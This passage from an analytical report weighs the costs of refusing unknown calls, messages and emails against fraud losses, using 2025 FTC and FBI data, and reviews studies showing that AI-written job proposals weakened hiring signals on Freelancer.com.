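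These figures give a rough value for L, but it depends heavily on which calls are counted. Dividing $10.5 billion by 30 billion calls gives a loss of 35 cents a call, on top of ten cents for attention. If an honest call is worth $5, as in the earlier example, answering is worthwhile when more than 8.4 per cent of unknown callers are honest. But L should be the loss per answered call, because a swindler can't rob someone who doesn't pick up. If people answered only three in ten of these calls, the loss was $1.17 per answered call and the threshold is 20.5 per cent. A national total is therefore not enough to decide whether to pick up the phone without a count of the calls that people answered.

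The FCC also recognised in its 2020 order that people's growing reluctance to answer calls has harmed businesses, healthcare providers and charities. In a footnote, it cited an estimate that a utility company loses $150 when a customer misses the reminder call and is out when the truck arrives. At ten cents a call, 1,500 nuisance calls cause the same loss. But the commission gave no total for the cost of missed contact, so the $13.5 billion does not include it.

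### Fraud reports for 2025

Fraud reports come from people who say they lost money, so they don't depend on assumptions about seconds and wages. Two American agencies publish the main totals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects reports of all kinds of fraud. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and publishes its figures in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

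| 2025 | FTC | FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports or complaints | 3 million | 1,008,597 |
| Losses | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Average per report | about $5,300 | $20,699 |
| Investment fraud | $7.9 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Government impersonation | about $920 million | $798 million |

The two totals can't be added to find how much Americans reported losing, because a victim can report the same loss to both agencies, and the FTC takes in reports from other organisations as well as from consumers. The FBI's categories also overlap. A fake investment scheme that used both cryptocurrency and AI would appear under investment and again in the FBI's figures for cryptocurrency ($11.4 billion) and AI ($893 million).

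Only part of this money went to strangers whom a more suspicious person would have ignored. The FBI's total includes stolen card details, data breaches and ransomware, which don't require the victim to believe anybody. The agency classes about 85 per cent of the losses, or $17.7 billion, as fraud that used the internet or other technology. Even this figure includes much of the $3 billion lost to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier the victim already knows.

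The FTC's imposter category is closer to the subject. It covers people who pretend to be a bank, a government agency or some other trusted party. Consumers reported losing $3.5 billion to them in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026). In some of the costliest of these frauds, a fake security alert leads the victim to move money to "protect" it. But imposters also use texts, social media and search results, so silencing unknown calls blocks only one of the ways they reach people.

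The largest losses were to cryptocurrency investment fraud, which Americans reported cost them $7.2 billion. The FBI says these swindlers typically make contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, then move the conversation to a messaging service and show the victim false profits. The swindler may no longer seem like a stranger by the time the victim sends any money.

Losses reported to the FBI rose about fivefold, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, but complaints rose by only 27 per cent. Most of the increase came from the average loss per complaint, which roughly quadrupled. The fivefold rise in losses therefore doesn't mean that a stranger's message is five times as likely to be fraudulent.

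### How much of it was AI?

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints linked to AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 per cent of all reported losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because victims can report only the AI that they noticed. Victims take a well-made fake voice for real, and nobody can tell from a fluent message whether a program wrote it.

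The figure is probably a sound minimum for losses from frauds in which AI played some part, although some victims may have blamed AI when the scammer didn't use it. It isn't a minimum for losses that AI caused, because investment fraud existed long before chatbots and many of these victims might have lost the same money to a human writing the same messages.

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Business email compromise with a known AI element cost over $30 million and romance scams $19 million. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, the use of voice cloning that gets the most attention, cost just over $5 million. This figure may be more complete than the others, because people who paid to rescue a relative may soon find out that the voice was fake. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that older adults bore $352 million of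 the total.

### Scaling up for the victims who say nothing

Many victims never report a fraud. Some are ashamed, some lost too little to bother, and others don't know they have been defrauded. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud while the fraud was still under way. According to SecureWorld, 78 per cent of them did not know it was a scam, so they could not have filed a complaint.

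One way to account for unreported losses is to scale up the reported ones, but the result depends heavily on the share that victims report. The FBI's total would imply true losses of about $42 billion if victims reported half of the money they lost, and about $149 billion if they reported only 14% of it.

Any such multiplier can mislead, because the share of victims who report may differ from the share of losses they report. If 90 victims lose $200 each and ten lose $20,000 each, their losses total $218,000. If one in ten of the first group and half of the second go to the police, the police receive 14 reports, covering $101,800. Dividing that sum by the 14 per cent of victims who reported gives an estimate of $727,000, more than three times the true figure.

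The error could also go the other way. Someone who lost a house deposit to a romance scammer may be more embarrassed, and so less likely to report it, than someone who lost $200 to a fake shop. The largest losses would then be missing most often. Reported losses are too low, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what share of their losses victims report.

Reports also leave out much of the harm fraud does to a victim beyond the money taken. The FBI says its ransomware loss figures normally exclude lost business, time, wages and equipment. The totals also omit the sleep a pensioner loses and the afternoon he spends on hold with his bank. All of these omissions make deception look less harmful than it is, and so make distrust look less worthwhile.

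Scaling up reported losses can't account for refused contact, because nobody reports it. When a phone silences a clinic's call, its owner doesn't file a complaint and the clinic doesn't report a crime.

### What a fall in losses would mean

Reported fraud rose by about a quarter in 2025, according to both agencies. If it falls, the reason could be that people have stopped answering, as in the earlier example.

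Suppose people in a country answer 10 billion calls from unknown numbers in one year and lose $10 billion to fraud on those calls. The next year they answer half as many and lose $5 billion. They lose less only because they answer fewer calls. The average loss per answered call is still $1, though a regulator who looked only at total losses would report that fraud had halved. If one call in ten was honest, people also missed 500 million honest calls that they would have answered a year earlier.

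Robocall volume is a poor guide to how much people lose. In early 2025 YouMail counted 14.2 robocalls per person per month, a figure the FCC cites alongside a similar estimate of 13 from Hiya, another call-protection company. For about 340 million people, YouMail's rate comes to some 58 billion robocalls a year, about the same as in 2019. Losses reported to the FBI grew severalfold over roughly the same period.

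YouMail's index is also a poor measure of nuisance, because some robocalls are wanted. Consumer Action points out that pharmacies, doctors' offices and schools make them. The FCC's 2020 order cites YouMail's 58 billion as a count of "unwanted" calls, but if 47 per cent of robocalls are scams, more than half are not. A drop in the index could mean fewer scam calls or fewer calls from pharmacies.

To tell whether people are safer or are just answering fewer calls, a regulator would need to know how many calls from unknown numbers people answered and how many of the unanswered ones were honest. The Chinese survey in which users missed 68 per cent of unknown calls gives partial evidence on the first figure. Estimating the second would require asking the callers.

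## Who goes unheard when unknown calls and messages are refused?

When a call comes from an unknown number, the phone company can block it, software can label it as likely spam, the phone can silence it, or the person can ignore it. The caller usually hears ringing or a voicemail greeting and rarely learns which of these happened. A clinic that calls a patient five times may conclude that the patient is careless, even if the patient's phone never rang.

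### What happens before anyone answers

Since 2019 the FCC has allowed American phone companies to block calls they suspect are illegal without asking each customer first. Companies and app makers identify suspicious numbers mostly by how many calls a number makes and how many people complain about it, according to *Spam Flagging and Call Blocking and Its Impact on Survey Research*, an early 2018 report by a committee of American pollsters (Dutwin, Blum and colleagues). Neither measure is good evidence of dishonesty. A hospital that calls 3,000 patients a day from one number has the calling pattern of a telemarketer, and some of those patients will report it as spam.

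While members of the committee were testing Hiya's call-blocking app, the National Immunization Survey, a US government study of vaccination, happened to sample one member's phone number. Some Hiya users had reported the survey's number as spam and others had correctly reported it as a government survey, so anyone who looked it up in the app would have seen both kinds of report.

People tend to believe spam labels on incoming calls. In surveys in December 2017 and January 2018, the polling firm SSRS showed smartphone owners a picture of Android's red "suspected spam" screen. Of roughly 2,500 Americans surveyed, 19 per cent in the first survey and 14 per cent in the second remembered seeing something like it. Nearly three quarters of those people had swiped the call away, and only about one in ten had answered it. The respondents had agreed to join a survey panel, so the rest of the public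 may be even less willing to answer a flagged call.

The phone itself can then screen the call. BGR's *iOS 26 Can Automatically Screen Incoming Calls For You* lists three settings for unknown callers in Apple's iOS 26, released in 2025: the phone can ring as normal, ask callers for information before it rings, or silence them. Screening is off until the owner turns it on (iGeeksBlog, *How to Use Call Screening on iPhone in iOS 26*). Silencing applies to any number the owner has not saved, so it can silence a dentist the owner has visited for years (Which?, *How to screen calls on iOS and Android to avoid scammers*). iOS 27 adds a warning about possible impersonation, also off by default (Christoffel (2026), *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here’s how to enable it*). Since 2018, an automated assistant on Google's Pixel phones has been able to answer calls and question callers.

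Asking unknown callers why they are calling is closer to selective trust than silencing them is, but it may not favour honest callers. A scammer's AI agent can give a plausible reason for a fraction of a cent. A nurse with a test result may not want to tell a machine why she is calling, and a clinic's recorded reminder can't reply.

Apple turns off the iPhone's silencing setting for 24 hours after the owner calls the emergency services, so that dispatchers can ring back. This doesn't help a transplant centre that calls without warning. A crisis line returning a call faces the same dilemma as UCLH about whether to hide its number, but the stakes are higher because a violent partner may see who rang.

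### How many unknown calls go unanswered

The best American evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020). In July 2020, Pew asked 10,211 adults what they generally do when they get a mobile phone call from an unknown number. Nineteen per cent said they answer, 67 per cent said they don't answer but check any voicemail, and 14 per cent said they ignore the voicemail too. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and doesn't sell anything to callers. But the survey is more than six years old, and people may not do what they say they do.

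People's willingness to answer unknown calls varies a lot between countries. In an international YouGov survey, 13 per cent of Americans and 14 per cent of Australians said they often answer numbers they don't recognise, compared with 31 per cent of people in China and 32 per cent in India.

Commercial surveys disagree about how many people never answer unknown calls. TNS's *75% of Americans Will Never Answer Calls from Unknown Numbers* (2022) gives the highest figure, and TNS promotes branded calling, which puts a company's name and logo on the receiver's screen. Information Security Buzz reports that a July 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans by Cloaked, a privacy company, found that about eight in ten rarely or never answer unknown calls or texts, but only a little over a quarter never answer calls. The gap is more likely to come from the wording of the questions or the choice of people asked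 than from a change in behavior over four years, and Pew's "generally" is a safer description than "never".

Pew's results only partly fit the idea that people refuse unknown calls because they fear fraud. Women were more likely than men to think that impostors often try to steal personal information, and they were less likely to answer. Black, Hispanic and lower-income adults also thought this more often than white and higher-income adults, but they were more likely to answer. One possible reason, which Pew didn't test, is that they have more to gain from unknown calls, such as those from employers or benefit offices. That would raise V in the break-even formula.

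The figure for China, that 68 per cent of unknown calls were missed in 2025, has a much weaker basis. 紫牛新闻's *AI“盲打”推销电话惹人烦* (2026), a news report on a July statement by Shanghai's consumer council, attributes it only to survey data "cited by media", and adds that people aged 25 to 40 missed 76 per cent. The figures spread widely when the topic trended online in October. According to 3DM (2026), the *People's Daily* repeated them, along with a finding that 56.6 per cent of respondents felt fear or hesitation when the phone rang. None of these reports identifies who ran the survey, who was sampled or what was asked, so the repetition adds no support.

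A second Chinese series shows the same trend but is equally hard to check. 羊城晚报's *人均日通话降至8.7分钟，为何国人不爱接电话了* (2026) reports that people answered 6.3 of every ten unknown calls in 2021 and 2.8 in 2025. Over the same years, average daily talking time on mobile phones fell from 12.6 minutes to 8.7. People were talking less on the phone with everyone, so distrust of strangers can't be the whole explanation.

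Age doesn't have a consistent effect either. Young adults in Pew's and YouGov's surveys were more willing than older ones to answer unknown numbers, but in the Chinese figures, people aged 25 to 40 missed more calls than average.

### How often the missed call was wanted

In Cloaked's survey, 66 per cent said they had missed an important call because they screened unknown numbers. One in three had missed a call from a doctor, hospital or other health provider. Employers or recruiters came next at 18 per cent, followed by pharmacies or insurers at 16 per cent and financial institutions at 15 per cent, according to a Cloaked executive cited in ConsumerAffairs' *Spam scams are making Americans ignore calls*.

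EMARKETER reports from the same survey that health calls make up 45 per cent of the legitimate calls Americans miss after mistaking them for spam. That figure can be a share of calls only if Cloaked counted calls, and surveys of this kind usually count people. If it means that 45 per cent of the people who had missed an important call had missed one from a health provider, they would be 30 per cent of the whole sample, close to the one in three reported elsewhere.

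Three other companies have published similar findings. Truecaller's *80% of Americans Ignore Important Calls Out of Fear of Scams* (2026) covers ignored texts as well as calls. Cloud Communications' *Two-Thirds of US Consumers Want More Accurate Caller ID Information* reports on a survey by Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services. ReverseLookup, which has a number-lookup service, published *Legitimate businesses are increasingly being mistaken for spam calls*.

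| Sponsor | People surveyed | What the sponsor sells | Had missed a wanted call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaked | 1,000 Americans, 2026 | Privacy services | 66% |
| Truecaller | Americans, 2026 | Caller identification | 82%, including texts |
| Numeracle | 2,020 Americans who had received spam or scam calls | Caller identity | 69% |
| ReverseLookup | 5,800 adults worldwide | Number lookup | 61% |

The survey results are fairly close, but every sponsor gains if the public believes that unidentified calls are a serious problem. The figures also don't measure how often people miss important calls. Cloaked's respondents received an average of 16 spam calls a month, or 960 in five years. The 66 per cent would include both someone who ignored all 960 and missed one important call in that time and someone who missed an important call every week. Only the second person clearly needs to change the setting.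 The surveys also leave out any wanted call that the receiver never found out about.

Truecaller's figure rose from 59 per cent in 2024 to 82 per cent in 2026. Robocall volume barely changed in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, so people may be growing more suspicious without receiving more automated calls. But a company's press release is weak evidence for a 23-point rise, which a change in the question could also explain.

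### What the callers lost

Appointment reminders are one of the few cases in which researchers measured the outcome. *Mobile phone messaging reminders for attendance at healthcare appointments* (Gurol-Urganci et al., 2013), a review of randomised trials, found that 67.8 per cent of patients attended without a reminder, 78.6 per cent after a text and 80.3 per cent after a phone call. A clinic that relied on phone calls would lose about 125 attendances per 1,000 appointments if patients stopped answering. Switching to texts would recover about 108 of them. The trials took place before spam filtering of texts became common, so texts may now recover fewer, but for a simple reminder the call is easy to replace.

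A text is a poor substitute for a call when a clinic needs to discuss something with a patient, such as a test result or a change of dose. EMARKETER suggests that providers text patients just before calling them. It also cites a survey in which 87 per cent of physicians said follow-up calls improve outcomes, though the survey measured doctors' opinions.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact tracing depended on people answering when health workers rang to say they might have caught the infection. *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties* (Lash and colleagues, 2020) reports that in June and July 2020, tracers failed to reach 25 per cent of named contacts in one North Carolina county and 48 per cent in another. Tracers will have had wrong numbers for some of these people, and others will have been at work, so the percentages are upper limits on refusal.

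Tracing would have had problems even if everyone had picked up, because 48 and 35 per cent of infected patients in the same counties named no contacts. Pew's survey from the same month also found that people who ignore both unknown calls and voicemails were less likely to be comfortable talking to a health official or to say they would quarantine. Counting each unanswered call as lost cooperation would therefore overstate the damage.

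Telephone polls have a longer record. Pew's response rate was 36 per cent in 1997, 9 per cent in both 2012 and 2016, and 6 per cent in 2018. Spam labels can't explain the whole decline, because 27 of the 30 points had gone by 2012 and the first call-blocking apps appeared in 2013. Gallup's *Spam and Call-Blocking Apps Challenge Survey Researchers* describes a decline over several decades and attributes part of it to mobile phones and changes in how people use them. Labels may have contributed to the last three points, which were lost after Android phones began showing spam warnings in July 2016. That drop raised the number of phone numbers a pollster needs for each interview from about 11 to about 17.

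Interviewers usually can't tell whether software has blocked their calls. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large American health survey, recorded 22,146 numbers as "call blocked" in 2016. Dutwin and colleagues estimate that such cases rose about eightfold between 2015 and 2017, though they had 2017 figures from only six states. Interviewers use the "call blocked" code only when something such as a recorded message suggests blocking, and would enter most silenced calls as "no answer".

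A low response rate makes a poll wrong only if the people who refuse hold different opinions from the people who answer. Otherwise it just raises the pollster's costs. But people who will talk to a stranger do differ from everyone else, in ways that weighting by age or income doesn't remove. In *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012), Pew compared its telephone respondents with those in a government survey that had a far higher response rate. In Pew's sample, 55 per cent had volunteered for an organisation in the past year, compared with 27 per cent in the government's. Pew found much smaller differences on most other questions. A telephone poll can therefore be fairly accurate about home ownership but badly wrong about how much people help their neighbours, which is a problem for anyone who uses such polls to measure trust.

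With iOS 26, Apple extended screening to text messages, letting iPhone owners send texts from unknown numbers to a separate folder. In a July 2025 memo, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which raises money for the party's Senate candidates, predicted that the change would cost it at least $25 million and Republicans as a whole more than $500 million. It reasoned that 70 per cent of small donations came through texts and that iPhones made up 60 per cent of American mobile phones. Multiplying those shares gives 42 per cent of small donations, but the loss would approach that only if every iPhone owner turned the setting on and none of them opened the folder. The committee's loss figures are predictions, made while it was lobbying against the change. It also counted every lost donation as a harm, although many recipients would have been glad to stop getting the texts.

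### Email from the wrong server

Email filters reject honest strangers less visibly than phones do. If the receiving server refuses a message, the sender gets an error notice, but if it accepts the message and puts it in the junk folder, the sender hears nothing. Many servers check shared blocklists of the internet addresses of machines that have sent spam.

An address on a blocklist often belongs to a server that many people share. Suppose a web-hosting company sends mail for 500 small businesses through one server, and a criminal breaks into one customer's account and sends a million fraudulent messages. When a blocklist adds the server's address, mail from the other 499 businesses starts bouncing. Those businesses can only complain to the host or move to another one.

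Some blocklist operators have blocked innocent senders on purpose. SPEWS, an anonymous blocklist of the early 2000s, widened its listings from a spammer's own addresses to neighbouring ones when the host refused to act, so that innocent customers would put pressure on the host. This may well have made hosts stricter, which would have reduced spam even for people who never saw the list, but customers at the neighbouring addresses had their email refused because of someone else's spam. Large providers have sometimes blocked email even more broadly. From late 2004 Verizon, an American phone and internet company, blocked much of the email sent to its customers from Europe, and it later settled a class action over it.

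Filters that scan the content of messages also make mistakes, and their results differ by provider. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, Iqbal and colleagues (2022) opened accounts with three providers and signed up for candidates' emails. Gmail sent far more right-wing than left-wing campaign mail to the spam folder, while Outlook and Yahoo sent more left-wing mail there. The same honest email can therefore reach the inbox at one provider and the spam folder at another. However, campaign emails are a doubtful test of false rejection because many people regard them as spam.

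A filtering mistake matters more when a few companies handle most people's mail. Between 2006 and 2012 the market share of the three largest webmail providers rose from 55 to nearly 85 per cent. Filtering was one of their advantages, because a provider with hundreds of millions of users sees each new spam campaign early and can learn from every user who marks a message as junk. One company's mistake can now cut a small charity off from a large part of its supporters.

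In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk email senders to prove which domain their mail comes from and to keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. For a newsletter with 10,000 Gmail readers, 30 complaints are enough to break that limit. Google applies the full rules to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and Microsoft introduced similar rules in 2025. These rules are fairer than a blocklist because they depend mainly on the sender's own conduct. But meeting them takes some technical skill, and the easiest way for a small organisation to do so is to pay a large company to send its mail.

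### How much voicemail and texts recover

Leaving a message may recover most of the loss from an unanswered call. By Pew's figures, a clinic that rings 100 patients from an unknown number would reach 19 of them. If it leaves a voicemail, another 67 should hear it, bringing the total to 86. *The State of SMB Missed Calls 2026* (Nestler, 2026) cites a less hopeful figure from eVoice, which sells phone services, that 82 per cent of people ignore voicemails from unknown numbers. Pew's much larger random sample deserves more weight, although its respondents may have been reporting what they mean to do rather than what they do.

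The journalist Wang Bin argues in the *Qianjiang Evening News* (2026) that refusing unknown calls has almost no effect on daily life in China, where most people use messaging apps. Couriers, hospitals and government offices can usually send a text or an app notification, and someone with an urgent reason will call again. Many people there already answer only when a number calls twice. Wang thinks they want callers to show good faith by making a small effort, and he suggests that institutions build on this habit by texting first.

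Lü Dewei, in the *Southern Metropolis Daily* (2026), likens the same shift to the unravelling of Akerlof's used-car market, with sales pitches and traps making up a growing share of the remaining calls. Both views can be right, because a hospital that switches to texts gets its own message through but doesn't help other honest callers who have no app.

Some honest callers remain unfamiliar however often they call. Chinese couriers and drivers use temporary virtual numbers that protect the customer's privacy but change from one job to the next, so customers can't save them. Shanghai's consumer council gave this as a reason not to block every unfamiliar number. It added that businesses have a legitimate need to contact potential customers for the first time.

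### Who is left with the loss

Large organisations can pay to make their calls recognisable. TNS found that 78 per cent of Americans would be more willing to answer a call that showed a brand they recognised. TransUnion's *Five survey insights on consumer calling behavior* reports that 73 per cent would be likely to answer if a company's name and logo appeared. In a First Orion survey cited in Contemporary OB/GYN's *Your patients aren’t taking your calls because they don’t know who’s calling*, 94 per cent said they were more likely to answer a call from a health provider if the number was clearly identified. All three firms sell or promote call branding, and people's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do. Logos aren't reliable evidence of who is calling either, since swindlers in China have displayed fake ones, according to Wang.

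A new plumber has no brand to display. Lü points out that Chinese businesses generally have to pay a commercial supplier to show a verified name, and thinks this service should be public. In the United States, small phone companies lag far behind large ones in vouching for their customers' numbers, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026), so a business can look more suspicious because of its phone company.

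A common estimate of these losses is that missed calls cost a small business $126,000 a year, often accompanied by the claim that 85 per cent of missed callers never call back. Nestler, whose company sells AI agents that answer phones, searched for the studies behind both numbers and found only sellers citing one another's websites. Nestler has little reason to mislead about this, since the numbers would help the company sell its agents. The 85 per cent figure may be a garbled version of a finding about people who hung up on automated menus. Both figures should count as unsupported.

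The better-documented figures on missed calls have little to do with distrust. A marketing firm, 411 Locals, tracked 85 small businesses for 30 days and found that they answered 37.8 per cent of calls. The callers were customers ringing a published number, and their calls probably went unanswered because staff were busy or out on a job, or because the business was closed.

Nestler also cites an estimate by Numa, another seller of such software, that a car dealership can lose up to $1.17 million a year in repairs. The estimate seems to assume 216 missed appointment calls a month at $450 each, for a dealership that misses more calls than three quarters of the others. At the average of 158 missed calls, the loss would be about $853,000. Both figures assume that every caller would have booked a repair and that none called back. If 37 per cent would have booked, a conversion rate Nestler quotes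 for sales calls in general, the second figure drops to about $316,000, and each customer who calls back lowers it further.

Some of the people who lose most can't pay for a better introduction or make contact another way. Deaf people and people with speech disabilities can telephone through a relay service, in which an operator reads out what the caller types. Many people who answer these calls hang up because a stranger explaining an unfamiliar procedure sounds like the start of a sales pitch. In its consumer advice, the FCC specifically asks people not to hang up. Businesses had some reason to be wary, because in the 2000s fraudsters used internet relay services to order goods with stolen cards, and operators had to read out whatever the fraudsters typed. A shop that hung up on every relay call avoided those orders but forced deaf customers to find another shop.

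## How do employers and other institutions treat strangers when good writing is cheap?

Most job applicants are strangers to the employer, who has to judge them largely by what they send. Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026), in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker*, cite a 2024 survey in which 94 per cent of Dutch firms screened applicants by their CVs and 80 per cent by their cover letters. A good letter once took some work, and employers used it as evidence about the writer. AI can now write one in seconds, so employers have to find other evidence, and much of it favours people with a track record.

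### Why a tailored letter used to mean something

A letter tailored to a particular job signals ability because it takes effort to write, and capable people find it easier. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973.

Suppose a small programming job would earn the worker $100 in profit, and a tailored letter raises the chance of getting it from 2 to 5 per cent. The letter is worth $3 to anyone who applies. A programmer who understands the job can write it in two minutes, which costs her $1 if her time is worth $30 an hour. Someone who barely understands the job would need ten minutes, which costs $5 at the same rate, so he sends a stock letter instead. The employer can't see how long anyone spent, but he can infer that whoever sent a tailored letter probably knows the work.

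If a program can write a good cover letter for a cent, capable and less capable programmers will both send one. Employers can no longer tell the two apart by their letters, so they ignore the letters, and the capable programmer loses her advantage even if she still writes her own.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this account in *Making Talk Cheap* on Freelancer.com, where people post small jobs and freelancers around the world bid for them. Each bid consists of a price and a short written proposal. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million bids they received. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a proposal in one click.

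To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal against the job post on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general qualities such as relevant experience and clear English. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. The researchers rescaled the total to a range of 0 to 18.

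Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay for tailoring. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a proposal and the average) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting their bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because the same worker scored higher when they spent longer on an application, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The effort was tiny, with workers applying an average of less than a minute and a half after opening the job post.

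| Observed on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more reputation | $28 | $46 |

The later scores and dollar values come from applications sent after late March 2024, by which time workers and employers had had a year to get used to the site's tool. The proposals did not all look alike, and their scores had become more spread out. But a high score no longer predicted that a hired worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longest tended to score lowest. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted a good result, but employers couldn't see how long that was.

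Employers also had more proposals to sort. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, using workers' prices and effort to infer their ability. They then removed written proposals and kept everything else the same, so employers could judge workers only by price and by visible facts such as reputation and country. The simulated employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Abler workers tended to need higher pay, so they were hired less often when employers gave more weight to price.

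The market as a whole changed much less. Average wages fell by 5 per cent and the total benefit to workers and employers by 1 per cent. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers. Most of the harm fell on capable workers who no longer got the job.

Nobody has observed the 19 and 14 per cent figures in a real market, and they probably overstate what had happened on the site by 2024. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, while real employers still put some value on tailoring. They had also begun to give more weight to reputation, which the simulation doesn't allow for.

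### From letters to work records

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the site's writing tool, using eight months of data from 2023 on 5.8 million bids for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring more simply, by how far a proposal used the same distinctive words as the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans got the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare changes in those workers' proposals with changes in everyone else's. Using the tool raised a proposal's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations.

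They then compared the whole market before and after the launch. The link between tailoring and callbacks, which on this site are private messages from the employer, weakened by 52 per cent, and the link with job offers disappeared. The tool may not have caused all of this, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch.

Workers who didn't use the tool were affected too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for proposals that came from the tool and by 36 per cent for the rest. Some of the other workers had probably used ChatGPT, but some had written every word themselves, and employers trusted their proposals less as well. Users of the tool therefore imposed an externality on people who did their own writing. Employers who had hired on the site before reduced the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and those who hadn't reduced it by a little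 over a quarter.

Employers turned to work records instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22 per cent. The share of jobs filled, the share completed and the wages paid did not noticeably change. Cui and colleagues suggest that work records partly made up for what employers could no longer learn from letters. Their results agree with Galdin and Silbert's, but both studies describe the same website, so they don't show that other labour markets reacted the same way.

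### Why capable newcomers lose

A newcomer might have a reputation score one standard deviation below a rival's but a proposal one standard deviation better tailored. By Galdin and Silbert's figures, these differences nearly cancelled out before ChatGPT, and she could match her rival's chances by bidding about $2 less. In 2024, when a typical bid was $140, she had to bid about $31 less.

A newcomer can build a record only by getting hired, so employers who insist on one never find out how good she is. One way to get hired is to work for very little. Galdin and Silbert's model implies that more than a quarter of workers would have paid to be hired, which they attribute to the future value of a good reputation. Someone with rent to pay may not be able to afford this.

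A worker's record is also a poor guide to the kind of ability that proposals used to reveal. Reputation and other visible facts explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in that ability. In the simulation, hiring rates changed much less for groups such as newcomers than they did by ability. Most of the change was within groups, where capable workers lost jobs to weaker ones with similar profiles. A platform could therefore find that newcomers get as much work as before, even though the best of them are being turned away.

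Neither study measured what happened to capable newcomers after ChatGPT's release. Cui and colleagues mention harm to newcomers only as a possibility. The number of newcomers did not fall, and the share of applications sent by workers who had never been hired on the site rose from 13 per cent before the release to 21 per cent after it. Each newcomer therefore had more rivals who looked the same to an employer.

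First-time job seekers elsewhere have no ratings, and their nearest equivalent is a referral from somebody the employer knows. AI hasn't made referrals easy to get, because people who recommend a bad candidate damage their own standing with the employer. But a capable applicant who knows nobody at the firm can't get one.

Employers may also fall back on worse evidence. Columbia Business School warns that evaluators may wrongly associate competence with gender, race or the university someone attended. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) notes that after some American reforms stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records, some employers relied more on demographic traits. Applicants with clean records could then lose out because of the group they belonged to.

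### When AI makes experts easier to identify

Writing with AI doesn't always hide a person's ability. In 2023 Cowgill and colleagues asked 343 people to write pitches for a job or a start-up, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. Everyone wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. About 800 evaluators who knew the field read the pitches, learned which ones were written with ChatGPT, and estimated how likely each writer was to have experience.

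Evaluators' errors in judging whether writers were experienced were 4 to 9 per cent larger when the writers had ChatGPT. That range comes from measures on a logarithmic scale, and the ordinary average of squared errors barely changed. Evaluators found it harder to tell experts from novices, but they didn't become more suspicious overall. On average, they gave writers a 45 per cent chance of being experienced whether or not the writers had used ChatGPT. They were also willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for better evidence, such as a background check.

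AI can hide skill if novices gain more from it than experts, or reveal skill if experts gain more. Suppose that without AI an expert's pitch scores 6 out of 10 and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds one point for the expert and three for the novice, both score 7 and the evaluator can't tell them apart. If it adds three for the expert and one for the novice, the gap grows from two points to four.

It isn't enough for experts to gain slightly more on average. Some people are simply better at using ChatGPT, whatever they know about the job, and to an evaluator that difference is noise. In the model that Cowgill and colleagues use, the quality of a pitch is

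s = a + e + g + ε,

where a is effort, e is expertise, g is the gain from AI and ε is chance. The evaluator sees only s and wants to know e, so accuracy depends on how closely the two are correlated. For one illustration the paper gives expertise and chance a variance of 1 and the gain from AI a variance of 2. The squared correlation between s and e is then 1/2 without AI, and with AI it is

(1 + c)² / (4 + 2c),

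where c is the covariance between expertise and the gain from AI, a measure of how strongly the two rise together. If they are unrelated, c is zero and the result is 1/4, half what it was without AI. AI makes evaluators more accurate only if c is above about 0.62, which means a correlation of at least 0.44 between expertise and the gain from AI. In theory a very negative covariance could help as well, because evaluators could learn to read a polished pitch as the mark of a novice, but Cowgill and colleagues think this is less likely in practice.

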